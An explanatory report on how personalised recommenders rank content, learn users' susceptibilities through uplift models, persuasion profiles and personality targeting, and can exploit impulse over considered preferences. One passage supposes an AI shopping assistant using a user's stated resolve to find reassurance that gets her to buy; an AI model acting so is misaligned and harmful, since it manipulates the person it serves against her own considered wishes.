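# Manipulation and respect for considered preferences in personalised recommender systems

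## What does a personalised recommender do, and what is a considered preference?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, products or adverts, for a particular user. Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Both used the simple rule that customers who bought this also bought that. Social media companies put recommenders at the centre of their products only in the 2010s. Recommenders now fill the feeds of Facebook, X, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and arrange much of what people come across on Spotify, Netflix and Amazon. In *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on recommenders and authenticity, Brown (2026) describes them as engines that determine what users see first and next.

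Personalisation means that two people who open the same app at the same moment see different things, mostly because of records of what each has done before. These records include things people did on impulse and later regretted. People disagree about whether a system that keeps catering to such impulses serves its users or exploits them. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing roughly how a feed is produced and what it can mean to say that a person wants something.

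### From the full catalogue to one feed

Platforms keep many details of their algorithms private, but the general design is publicly known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it in four stages, using company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower place later on. They generally do this once for all users. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool, which may hold millions of items, to 500 or so that could plausibly interest the user. Speed matters more than precision at this stage, so some platforms gather recent posts from accounts the user follows, while others run a small model that approximates the ranking model with less computation. In the ranking stage, the software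 gives each remaining item a score meant to capture the value of showing it to this user now, and sorts the items by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order so that the list works as a whole, for instance by spreading out ten posts from the same author. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a commercial reason for re-ranking, which is that a monotonous feed may hold attention better today but wear people out over the following months.

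Ranking is the stage that matters most for questions about what people want. The platform trains machine-learning models on past behaviour to predict how likely a given user is to like, comment on or share a given item, and a formula then combines the predictions. Brown reproduces a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues:

> Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

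Pr(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the item, and dwell time is how long the user is expected to look at it. The four terms with a plus sign measure engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent. The three terms with a minus sign estimate what kind of item it is, regardless of what the user does with it.

The minus terms can change the ranking, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a friend's holiday photographs have a 20 percent chance of a like, 5 percent of a comment and 1 percent of a share, with an expected dwell time of 0.1 minutes. Their engagement terms add up to 0.85. A teasing headline has only a 5 percent chance of a like, but 5 percent of a comment, 2 percent of a share and an expected dwell time of 0.3 minutes, so its engagement terms add up to 1.60. On engagement alone, the headline ranks first. If the clickbait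 detector assigns a probability of 1 percent to the photographs and 10 percent to the headline, the totals fall to 0.75 and 0.60, and the photographs rank first.

The public code for X's recommender predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results (X, 2026). In August 2026 the company also published the weights, which are rarely public for such systems. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply for 5 and copying a post's link for 20, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report in the Russian trade press, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). Pressing "not interested" counted for −43.2 and reporting a post for −234.

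The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, not counts of likes and reports. Some readers wrongly concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. Antipov explains that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less probable than a like. At a thousandth of the probability, the report term subtracts a little under half of what the like term adds. Without a very large weight, such a rare event would hardly affect the score.

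Companies choose weights like these and revise them. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code from December 2026, already puts a like at about 0.7 and "not interested" at −55.72. Thorburn and colleagues describe several ways of setting the weights. Some platforms personalise them, and some use an algorithm to search for the weights that best serve a single larger goal, such as keeping users from leaving. A change in the interface can also call for new weights. If designers enlarge the like button, more people press it and each press means less.

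Platforms, then, do not maximise engagement alone. Thorburn and colleagues say so outright, as does a Lawfare article by a group that includes several people who work on policy at Instagram. The article lists survey answers and the freshness of content among the other signals, and argues that a company hoping to last has to care whether people enjoy the platform. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that engineers add other signals because ranking by predicted reactions "may or may not optimize for *value*". Still, engagement remains the core of the calculation. On X, even the large penalties in the published formula depend on predictions of what users will do, such as block, mute or report.

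### Why platforms came to trust behaviour over ratings

Engineers distinguish explicit from implicit feedback. People give explicit feedback on purpose, such as by rating a film or filling in a survey. They produce implicit feedback just by using a service, through what they click, how long they watch, where they pause and what they skip. A like falls in between, since it is deliberate but takes a fraction of a second.

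Recommenders once relied mainly on users' ratings. Netflix built its early recommender to suggest films that a customer would rate highly on a scale of one to five. In 2006 it released 100 million ratings by half a million users and promised a million dollars to whoever could best improve its predictions. It has since moved to a more complex approach. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), the industry has widely abandoned rating-based systems because they predicted behaviour less well.

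The quantity of implicit feedback explains much of this. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average twenty seconds and skipping half of them. That person leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos, far more than anyone would rate by hand. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, add two further advantages that researchers had identified by 2008. Behaviour avoids the ambiguity of rating scales, on which two people can give different scores to express the same opinion, and it reflects what people do, which may differ from what they say.

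Behaviour can also be measured soon after a post is shown. A company may care about advertising revenue, contented customers and perhaps civic goals, but as Narayanan points out, there is no good way to trace any of these back to the choice of one post for one user. Engagement can be measured for every post shown, so it is used as a stand-in for the larger goals, on the assumption that people who engage will come back.

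These are good reasons, and the last advantage on Gamba and colleagues' list is a strong one, because people do give five stars to the documentary and then watch the comedy. But the comparison that ratings lost tested how well behaviour could be predicted. Predicting the next click more accurately doesn't establish that a system is better at predicting what people would be glad to have watched.

Around 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos chiefly by how likely a viewer was to click and turned to expected watch time. Ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, and a viewer who leaves after ten seconds has presumably been misled. Gamba and colleagues add a second explanation, which they consider compatible with the first, that longer sessions carry more advertising. Both clicks and watch time measure behaviour, and Gamba and colleagues consider it unresolved whether watch time tracks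 satisfaction any better.

An example in Brown shows how little a single measurement may reveal. A person scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more. She may have found it merely eye-catching and think watching that sort of thing is a waste of time. She may have watched it because she hated it, or her husband may have started talking to her and she never looked at the screen. In each case the log records the same twelve seconds, and she will probably be shown more videos of that kind. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein makes a similar complaint in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), objecting that platforms treat angry engagement as a wish for more.

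### Revealed, stated and considered preferences

The late-night shopper is an invented example. She has resolved to stop buying clothes late at night, and has told her friends, because she spends more than she means to and leaves half of what arrives in its packaging. But several times a week, she opens a shopping app after midnight and taps on discounted coats and shoes, and she occasionally buys something.

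Economists have used the idea of revealed preference since Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938. A person's revealed preference is what we infer they want from what they choose or do. By that standard, the shopper wants discounted coats. A recommender that learns from taps and purchases infers preferences in the same way.

The economist Amartya Sen criticised this inference in the 1970s. As Brown summarises him, choices alone do not reveal preferences, because much of what goes on in a person's mind never shows in the act. An observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether he is enjoying a reward he thinks he has earned or is ashamed of having bought another packet. Sen argued that finding out requires other sources of information, "including introspection and discussion". Franklin and colleagues cite a formal counterpart to this argument from 2018, in which Stuart Armstrong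 and Sören Mindermann showed that observation cannot determine both what an agent prefers and how rational the agent is without added assumptions about what counts as acting well. The shopper may want coats and be pursuing them sensibly, or she may want to stop and keep slipping, and her taps fit both explanations equally well, however many more of the same sort are recorded.

The obvious remedy is to ask her. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and the shopper says she wants to stop. But answers can be unreliable too. Franklin and colleagues note that people do not always report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can affect the answer. Someone may say in a survey that she wants more foreign news because she would like to be seen as the sort of person who does. The shopper might promise more than she means if the question comes at noon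 from a friend who has just lectured her about money.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires lets us describe her conflict and still accept both the taps and the promise as genuine. A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as a coat or a cigarette. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as a smoker's desire not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt's standard example is the unwilling addict, who is moved by a craving he would rather be without and whom he called a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". When the two levels agree, a person acts on motives she endorses. Brown calls this volitional alignment and treats it as one part of being true to oneself. The late-night shopper lacks it after midnight, because she wants the coat and also wants to be rid of that desire.

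A second-order desire can still reflect poor judgment. The shopper may have resolved to stop buying coats in a fit of shame, or because she misread her bank statement and thinks she is poorer than she is. Philosophers and economists therefore often appeal to a more demanding standard, which Franklin and colleagues call an idealised preference and this report calls a considered preference. This is what a person wants on reflection, when adequately informed and not swayed by impulse. If the shopper looked calmly at her finances and her full wardrobe and still wanted to stop, then stopping would be her considered preference. If she concluded that she could afford the coats and enjoyed them, it would not be, whatever she had told her friends.

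A considered preference is therefore partly hypothetical. Neither logs nor survey questions reliably reveal it, so anyone who wants to respect it must work from imperfect evidence. The definition is also open to challenge, because it is not obvious why calm judgements should have authority over excited ones. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they cite research in which emotional decisions were the more consistent ones. In their view, what counts as proper reflection depends on a person's meta-preferences, meaning the preferences she would prefer to have, and a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary desire.

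The conflict between her two wants matters in practice because the shopping app's ranking stage favours one of them. Suppose that she scrolls past coats in the daytime but taps on one discounted coat in five after midnight. A model trained to predict taps, with the hour among its inputs, becomes more accurate by giving coats a higher chance of a tap after midnight. The formula then moves them to the top of her screen when she is least able to resist them. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about her resolution. Penalties of the kind X uses would not help her much, because at half past midnight she is interested in the coats and has no reason to press "not interested". The shop could subtract points for items she is likely to return, since a return is also behaviour it can record, but it would have no such record of her regret about a coat she keeps.

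There is still a case for following her taps. She is an adult, she can see the price, and a company that hid the coats for her own good would be guessing about what she really wants. Her resolution may have been a passing mood, and her taste for bargains the lasting preference. But she has decided how she wants to live, and a system that gets better at finding the moments when her resolve fails makes it harder for her to live that way. Whether this would be manipulation depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Either way, the system has to favour one of her wants over the other, because space at the top of the screen is limited and an item that suits one takes the place of something that might have suited the other.

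## How does a recommender learn what a person is susceptible to?

The shopping app's software can use records of what the late-night shopper and other customers did to produce the working equivalent of a note that she has trouble resisting coats after midnight, without anyone at the company having to write one. It uses the same methods that find a good novel for a keen reader.

### From a log to a prediction

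The ranking model learns from a log. Each row records which item the app showed, to whom and when, and what the person then did. The model learns to predict that response from the rest of the row.

One common method gives every user and every item a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the log. Real vectors can have hundreds of entries, but in this invented example they have two. The shopper's vector is (0.2, 1.5), a heavily discounted coat has (0.5, 1.2) and a full-price coat has (0.5, −0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a score of 1.9 for the discounted coat and −1.1 for the full-price one. A higher score means a higher predicted chance of a tap. The second number seems to track something like a weakness for bargains, though no engineer defined or named it.

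People who tap on similar things end up with similar vectors, so one customer's response to an offer affects the predictions for others. Platforms also compare users by age, location, language and whom they follow, but Brown reports that past behaviour matters most. A new customer who taps on two flash sales may soon see a third, because thousands of earlier customers who started that way went on to buy.

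The model can use the time of day and the last few items shown, so its predictions for the same shopper can change within a single visit.

But the log covers only what the app has shown her. If the app has never offered her handbags at night, it has no record of how she would respond. Platforms therefore sometimes show users items whose appeal to them is uncertain, which is called exploration. They also run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a page or an offer and compare what the groups do.

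### Propensity and susceptibility

Suppose that Ana and Ben each buy something 10 percent of the time when an app shows them a midnight offer. Without the offer, Ana would buy 9 percent of the time and Ben 1 percent. The offer adds 1 percentage point for Ana and 9 for Ben, so Ben is far more susceptible to it, even though they have the same propensity to buy when they see it. A system that targets the likeliest buyers would rank them equally, but one that targets the effect of the offer would pick Ben.

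Statisticians write the individual treatment effect, the difference an action makes to one person, as

> τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

where Yᵢ(1) is what person i does with the offer and Yᵢ(0) is what the same person does without it. Nobody can observe both at the same moment. What a company can estimate is the average effect among people who share the same recorded characteristics, x:

> τ(x) = Pr(buy | offer, x) − Pr(buy | no offer, x)

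The difference measures the effect of the offer if the app chose at random who saw it. If the app had instead sent the offer to its keenest customers, the difference would partly reflect how keen they already were.

Uplift modelling estimates τ(x) and uses it to choose whom to target. In the simplest version, the company withholds the offer from a random group of customers. It trains one model on the people who saw the offer and another on those who did not, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's for each new customer. The result can be negative, since some people buy less when they see the offer.

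A feed that optimises only for taps can use propensity, the predicted chance of a tap, as a stand-in for susceptibility, the effect of showing the post. Nobody can tap on a post that never appears, so the baseline is close to zero and the two quantities are almost the same. They differ for outcomes that can happen without the post, such as a purchase or a return visit the next day.

A large effect does not by itself indicate weakness. Ben's uplift of 9 points could mean that he is fighting the same habit as the late-night shopper, or that he had wanted a winter coat for weeks and was waiting for a price he could afford.

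### Learning which appeals work on whom

A system can also learn which style of appeal persuades a person. In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, Kaptein and Eckles (2012) had 179 students rate science-fiction novels, each shown with a short reason for its selection. Some reasons appealed to consensus, such as a million copies sold, and others to authority or scarcity. Every student saw more than one appeal of each kind, so the researchers could estimate how each kind affected each student.

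The consensus appeals raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect was negative for 41 percent of the students. Many of those estimates were noisy, and only 13 percent of the students had a statistically significant negative effect. A second experiment, with three sessions about a week apart, found similar variation between students, so passing moods could not explain most of it. Personality questionnaires explained only a small part. On this evidence, a company can learn more about which appeals work on someone by trying several and recording the responses than by asking about their personality.

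Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, built a system that does this and called its record of each user a persuasion profile. For each user and each type of message, the system estimates the chance of success as

> (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

Here n is the number of times this user has received the message, k is the number of times it worked, μ is the success rate expected initially, for example from other users, and M is the weight given to that expectation. Suppose a message works on 70 percent of people but has worked on this user only 3 times in 10. If M is 10, the estimate is (3 + 7) / 20, or 50 percent. After a hundred messages with the same 30 percent success rate, it would be about 34 percent, because her own record would count for more than the initial expectation. To choose the next message, the system draws a random value from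 the range of plausible success rates for each type of message and sends the type with the highest draw. This way it keeps trying messages it knows little about and gradually settles on the ones that work.

They tested the system in 2011 on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service, who wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Users who had not uploaded data for three or six days received an email reminder. One group got the plain reminder, and a second got an added appeal to authority, which people in an earlier survey had rated the most motivating. A third got a random mix, and the fourth got messages chosen from their persuasion profiles. A reminder counted as successful if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

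The plain reminder had the highest success rate, at 28.5 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for the profiles, 25.6 percent for the random mix and 24.2 percent for authority. These differences were not statistically significant. The profiles showed a benefit only over time. Reminders became less effective as people received more of them, but this decline was slower with profiles than with the plain or authority messages. Even then, the profiles did not significantly outperform the random mix, so variety may account for much of the gain. Choosing messages by profile may also have helped little because people in the survey had found none of them very convincing.

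Kaptein and van Halteren point out that a persuasion profile describes which ways of making a request work on a person, not what the request is for. A shop could in principle use a profile from a fitness service, because the profile records that someone responds to claims of scarcity or trusts experts, whatever the product.

### Advertisements matched to personality

Other researchers start by inferring people's personalities from what they do online. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (2023) cites a finding that an algorithm with 300 Facebook likes can judge a person's personality more accurately than the person's spouse can. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such inferences help to sell things. The researchers used a database that paired people's likes with their answers to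 a personality questionnaire. Liking "Stargate", for example, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. Facebook let advertisers target people by their likes, so the researchers could use these likes to reach introverts or extraverts.

In their first study, they advertised a beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women, using some advertisements written for extraverts and others for introverts. The advertisements led to 390 purchases. About 15 per 100,000 women bought something when the advertisement matched their inferred personality, compared with 10 per 100,000 when it didn't (an odds ratio of 1.54). Matching had no effect on clicks.

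The second study promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. Matching the advertisement to the person's openness raised installations by about 30 percent overall, but the gain came from people low in openness, of whom 0.96 percent installed the app after the matching advertisement and 0.41 percent after the other. Among people high in openness, the figures were 0.48 and 0.53 percent, which did not differ significantly. In the third study, a gentler text aimed at the introverted audience of a puzzle game raised installations from 0.32 to 0.37 percent.

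The relative effects are sizeable but the absolute effects are tiny, as is normal in online advertising. Matz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they inferred each person's personality from a single like.

In 2018, Eckles and colleagues objected that the users had not been randomly assigned to advertisements. An advertiser chooses the audience, but Facebook's software selects who within that audience sees each advertisement, favouring people likely to respond. If the software showed the matched advertisements to people more inclined to buy, the matched groups would buy more even if the wording made no difference. Braun and Schwartz call this divergent delivery (2021) and explain how it can distort the size and even the sign of a measured effect (2024). Matz and colleagues' first two studies tested both kinds of advertisement on both kinds of audience. That rules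 out the possibility that one advertisement was better overall or one audience bought more overall, but not divergent delivery.

A properly randomised experiment gives a firmer answer to a broader question, which is what all of Facebook's targeting does together. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, studied 1,810 American users who had installed a browser extension. For some of them, the extension replaced targeted advertisements with ones that Facebook had shown to other people. These users' clicks on advertisements fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, and in the long run they spent 13 percent less active time on Facebook. After six weeks of the swap, the researchers asked how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, but this amount did not change.

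Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take the results to mean that targeting improves the match between people and advertisements, and they see no sign that advertising depends on exploiting users. This is a reasonable explanation of why people click, but an advertisement that catches someone at a weak moment also gets more clicks, and the experiment did not measure whether people were glad of what they clicked on.

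The experiment also found evidence that Facebook may adapt to how much advertising each person will tolerate. Advertisements made up about one in eight items in the average feed, but stable differences between people accounted for 67 percent of the daily variation in that share. This fits a pricing rule in the researchers' economic model, under which a platform earns most by showing more advertisements to the people whom advertisements drive away least.

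### The 2017 document on teenagers' emotions

Moods change faster than personalities, so a company that could follow them might learn when to approach someone as well as how. On 1 May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document that seemed to describe this. Two Australian Facebook executives had written it, according to The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017). It described how monitoring posts, comments and interactions could help to work out when young users in Australia and New Zealand felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". RNZ's *Is Facebook selling information about your mood to advertisers?* (2017) quotes it on moments when they "need a confidence boost". According to *Facebook helped advertisers target teens who feel "worthless"* (2017), the document also reported that teenagers posted more about building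 confidence early in the week and more about their achievements at the weekend.

Facebook acknowledged that the research existed and had reached an advertiser, but called the story's premise misleading. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), the company said it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. The company admitted that the work had bypassed its normal research review.

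The episode is therefore good evidence that people at Facebook studied the emotional states of young users and shared the results with an advertiser, but not that anyone bought advertising aimed at unhappy teenagers. In principle, a system trained on clicks could reach such teenagers without a mood label. If sad teenagers scroll in a recognisable way late on Sunday and then tap on diet products, a model could learn to associate that scrolling with those taps.

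### Messages written for one person

Personalised advertising used to be limited by the need for someone to write each version of a message. Language models remove most of that work. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write messages matched to people's psychological profiles. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, these messages had more influence than non-personalised ones.

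How much personalisation adds is still in dispute. It can help only to the extent that people respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that some earlier research casts doubt on whether they do, although most scholars accept that targeted messages work. In politics, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) reports that campaign staff clearly believe in targeting, while a number of academic studies have found "more muted and conditional results". Kaptein and Eckles found large differences between people, but they studied ratings of novels, and someone's response to a bestseller label may reveal little about her response to an argument about taxes.

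Telling people that they are being targeted doesn't seem to protect them much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) used real political advertisements from Facebook and a language model to estimate how well each would appeal to people high or low in openness. In a pilot study with 565 participants, half saw a pop-up warning before the targeted advertisements, but it did not significantly reduce the advertisements' persuasiveness. In the main studies, advertisements matched to participants' openness were also still more persuasive when participants were warned.

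Assistants that recommend products in conversation can combine these methods with much richer evidence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) surveys ways for a language model to build up a vector for each user, much as a feed does. The model can learn from ratings, corrections, edits to its answers and the course of the conversation, and it can adjust to signs of urgency or stress. Gârbacea favours such personalisation because a model trained on average preferences suits nobody especially well, and cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15 to 30 percent better. Gârbacea also lists psychological manipulation among the risks and proposes safety limits that stay the same whatever the user's profile.

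A shopper might tell a shopping assistant of this kind things that a log of taps doesn't record. If the late-night shopper mentions that she is trying to stop buying coats, the assistant could help her stop, but it could also use the remark to work out which kind of reassurance would get her to buy another.

### When better knowledge helps and when it harms

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, use a mathematical model to study when a platform's knowledge helps a customer and when it harms her. At every moment, the platform offers her one of several products at a price. A good product is worth 1 to her and a bad one is worth 0, but she cannot see a product's quality. She learns about it only through bad news, which arrives at random while she uses a bad product and proves that it is bad.

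However, some bad products start out "glossy", and no bad news about them arrives while the gloss lasts. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts for 1/ρ on average. One of the paper's examples is mobile games such as *Candy Crush*, which draw players in with attractive graphics and early successes.

As long as the customer hears no bad news about a product, she grows more confident in it, and the platform charges exactly what she believes it is worth. Without big data, the platform knows no more than she does, so it offers whichever product she thinks is best until bad news arrives. Big data lets it predict from the behaviour of similar people which products will be glossy for her. She doesn't realise it can do this, so she draws no conclusions from what it offers.

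An example with invented numbers shows what the platform gains. Suppose that she gives each of two products a 50 percent chance of being good, and that half of bad products, and no good ones, start out glossy. The platform knows that the first product is glossy and the second is not. Both initially sell for 0.50. The first is certainly bad, so she loses 0.50 for every unit of time she uses it. The second has a two in three chance of being good, given that it is not glossy, so at first she gains about 0.17 on average.

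If gloss fades quickly, the first product soon disappoints her and its price drops to zero. The platform then earns more by steering her to the second, which is also better for her. If gloss lasts, the first product keeps selling and its price climbs towards 0.67 as she becomes more confident. The second still carries a one in three risk that bad news will end its sales, so the platform earns more by steering her to the first, which it knows is worthless.

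Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. When ρ is high enough, the platform's extra knowledge raises both its profits and the customer's expected welfare. When ρ is low enough, profits still rise, but the customer's expected welfare falls, and so does the combined welfare of the two. A longer catalogue can then make things worse because it is more likely to contain a glossy product. The proof of this last result assumes that the catalogue is already large enough and that the customer starts with similar expectations of every product.

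The harm depends on the customer not knowing what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if she did, she could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform might then be unable to use its knowledge. They think most people do not understand what platforms know, and they leave open whether manipulation would last once people got used to big data. Their model also has only one platform, so the customer cannot leave for a more honest competitor. They suggest policies to support new competitors, limit data collection and make companies more open about how they use data.

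In Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Makhdoumi lists the mechanisms behind impulse buying among the forces that platforms can predict and may exploit. In the model itself, though, gloss is a mistaken belief about the product, and the late-night shopper may know exactly what the coats are like. Her case is closer to those studied by Liu and colleagues in 2023, whose work Acemoglu and colleagues regard as complementary to their own. In that work, sharing data helps people get products they want, but it also lets firms find and exploit failures of self-control. More openness about the coats or the data might not help her much, because she wants the coats at midnight and wishes she did not.

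## Why can a system that tries to please people misread what they want?

A company that didn't care about profit and only wanted to show people what they would be glad to see would still have to interpret the twelve-second view in Brown's example. The record would be the same whether the woman enjoyed the video, was angered by it, or had her husband talking to her while it played. If the video merely caught her eye, Brown says she may have no preference between it and the video she skipped, may prefer the kind she skipped, or may think both a waste of time and want a third kind. These six readings call for different recommendations. Brown adds that when a flashy video catches someone's eye, she hardly decides to watch it, so there may be no choice from which to infer a preference.

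Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that bad recommendations have a deeper cause than the one people often blame, which is that platforms earn money from attention. The platform in their model tries only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in front of him. A kind host might refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If he had been eating salad, refilling the bowl would have been fine. A volunteer who wrote a browser extension to re-order people's feeds would have the same problem as the host, because they too could observe only behaviour.

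### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the user as two decision-makers. The impulsive self, which they call system 1, reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self, system 2, looks ahead and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as she still wants more.
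- W is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance, after each item, that the impulsive self goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content.

A visit has two phases. At first the user still wants more. After each item there is a chance of 1 − q that she has had enough, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item leaves her better off by v − W. Once she has had enough, she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. She watches one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items on average. These give her nothing, and each costs her W. Therefore:

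> Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
>
> Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self foresees this and stays away. The table shows some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| q | p | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
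| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With q at 0.8, raising p makes sessions longer and the user worse off. When p reaches 5/6, she gains nothing from a visit, and if it goes any higher, she quits. With q at 0.9 and no moreishness, sessions also average ten items, but she gains 10. A platform that tracks average session length would record the same number in both cases.

A complete record of session lengths would not always help either. Swapping p and q leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged, because the formula treats the two phases alike. If v is 3, a user with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 gains 7 from an average visit of five items, while a user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.75 gains 1 from an average visit of the same length.

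### Where longer sessions lead

Suppose the platform keeps experimenting with its content and adopts whatever lengthens sessions. If its changes happen to raise only p, each one looks like an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that session length along this path always peaks where the user's utility reaches zero. The peak cannot come earlier, because as long as she gains anything from a visit, she keeps coming, and slightly more moreish content would keep her longer. If p rises any further, she goes "cold turkey" and stops visiting. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then loses her without warning.

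The user's utility stays at or above zero only because her reflective self correctly predicts how a visit will go and can refuse it. Utility could fall below zero for someone who opens the app out of habit. It could also fall below zero for someone who comes across a video embedded in another site because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, she never gets the chance to refuse.

But content that appeals to impulse can also be worth watching, as a good joke is. Suppose that in the example above, v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. At p = 0.5, each item is worth 2.4 and the user's utility is 6, compared with 5 when there was no moreishness. As p rises further, her utility falls, because the additional unwanted items reduce it by more than the better content raises it. Her utility is back to 5 at p = 0.75 and reaches zero at about 0.9, where sessions are longest, at nearly 14 items. Session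 length rises throughout, so the platform cannot use it to tell when to stop raising p.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. In the second case, someone who wants to mend a tap may sit through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done, so session length misleads even though no impulse is involved. If p is 0 and v is 1.3, a series with q = 0.9 lasts ten items and yields 3, whereas the content in the first row of the table yields 5 in half the time.

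By the same analysis, maximising session length comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, suppose that moreishness p never exceeds 0.05, value v always lies between 1.95 and 2.05, and the best feed holds the user for five items. The best feed would give her a utility of about 5, and the most engaging feed would give her at most about 0.6 less.

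### Looking for signs of moreishness

A platform therefore needs to find out which kind of content it has. Some people regret the time they spend online, but their regret alone does not identify the content responsible. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several sources of evidence. Surveys can show whether changes that lengthen sessions also make people more satisfied. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Longer sessions among a shrinking number of visitors are another warning sign.

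Changes to the interface can also help identify moreish content. Autoplay raises p because it starts the next video before the reflective self can intervene. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

Break reminders have the opposite effect. In the model, a break is an item with little value and little pull, which does nothing to satisfy the user's interest. Suppose a platform replaces one item in ten with a break that has no value and no pull. With the content in the third row of the table, where p is 0.8, average sessions shorten from 9 items to about 8.1, breaks included, and the user's utility rises from 1 to about 1.9. With the content in the first row, where p is 0, the breaks lower her utility from 5 to about 4.4. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, the platform has evidence that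 they had already had enough.

### What people would do instead

Recommending whatever people would value most on reflection often fails as a remedy. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) explain why in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of the three ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix when it still posted DVDs, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

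Their model concerns which item people choose rather than how long they stay. Each option has an enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest score:

> Score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and temptation dominates when λ is low. The options always include something outside the platform, such as another app, sleep or homework.

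An example with invented numbers shows why the outside option matters. Suppose that λ is 0.25 and the user would otherwise scroll through another app, which has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6, for a score of 4.75. A serious documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores only 3.5, so if the platform recommends it, she scrolls through the other app instead and gets an enrichment of 1. A popular science video with 5 for both scores 5, so she watches it and gets 5. But if the platform also recommends a cat video with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9, she picks that and gets only 2. The extra recommendation would not have harmed her if she always chose what was best for her.

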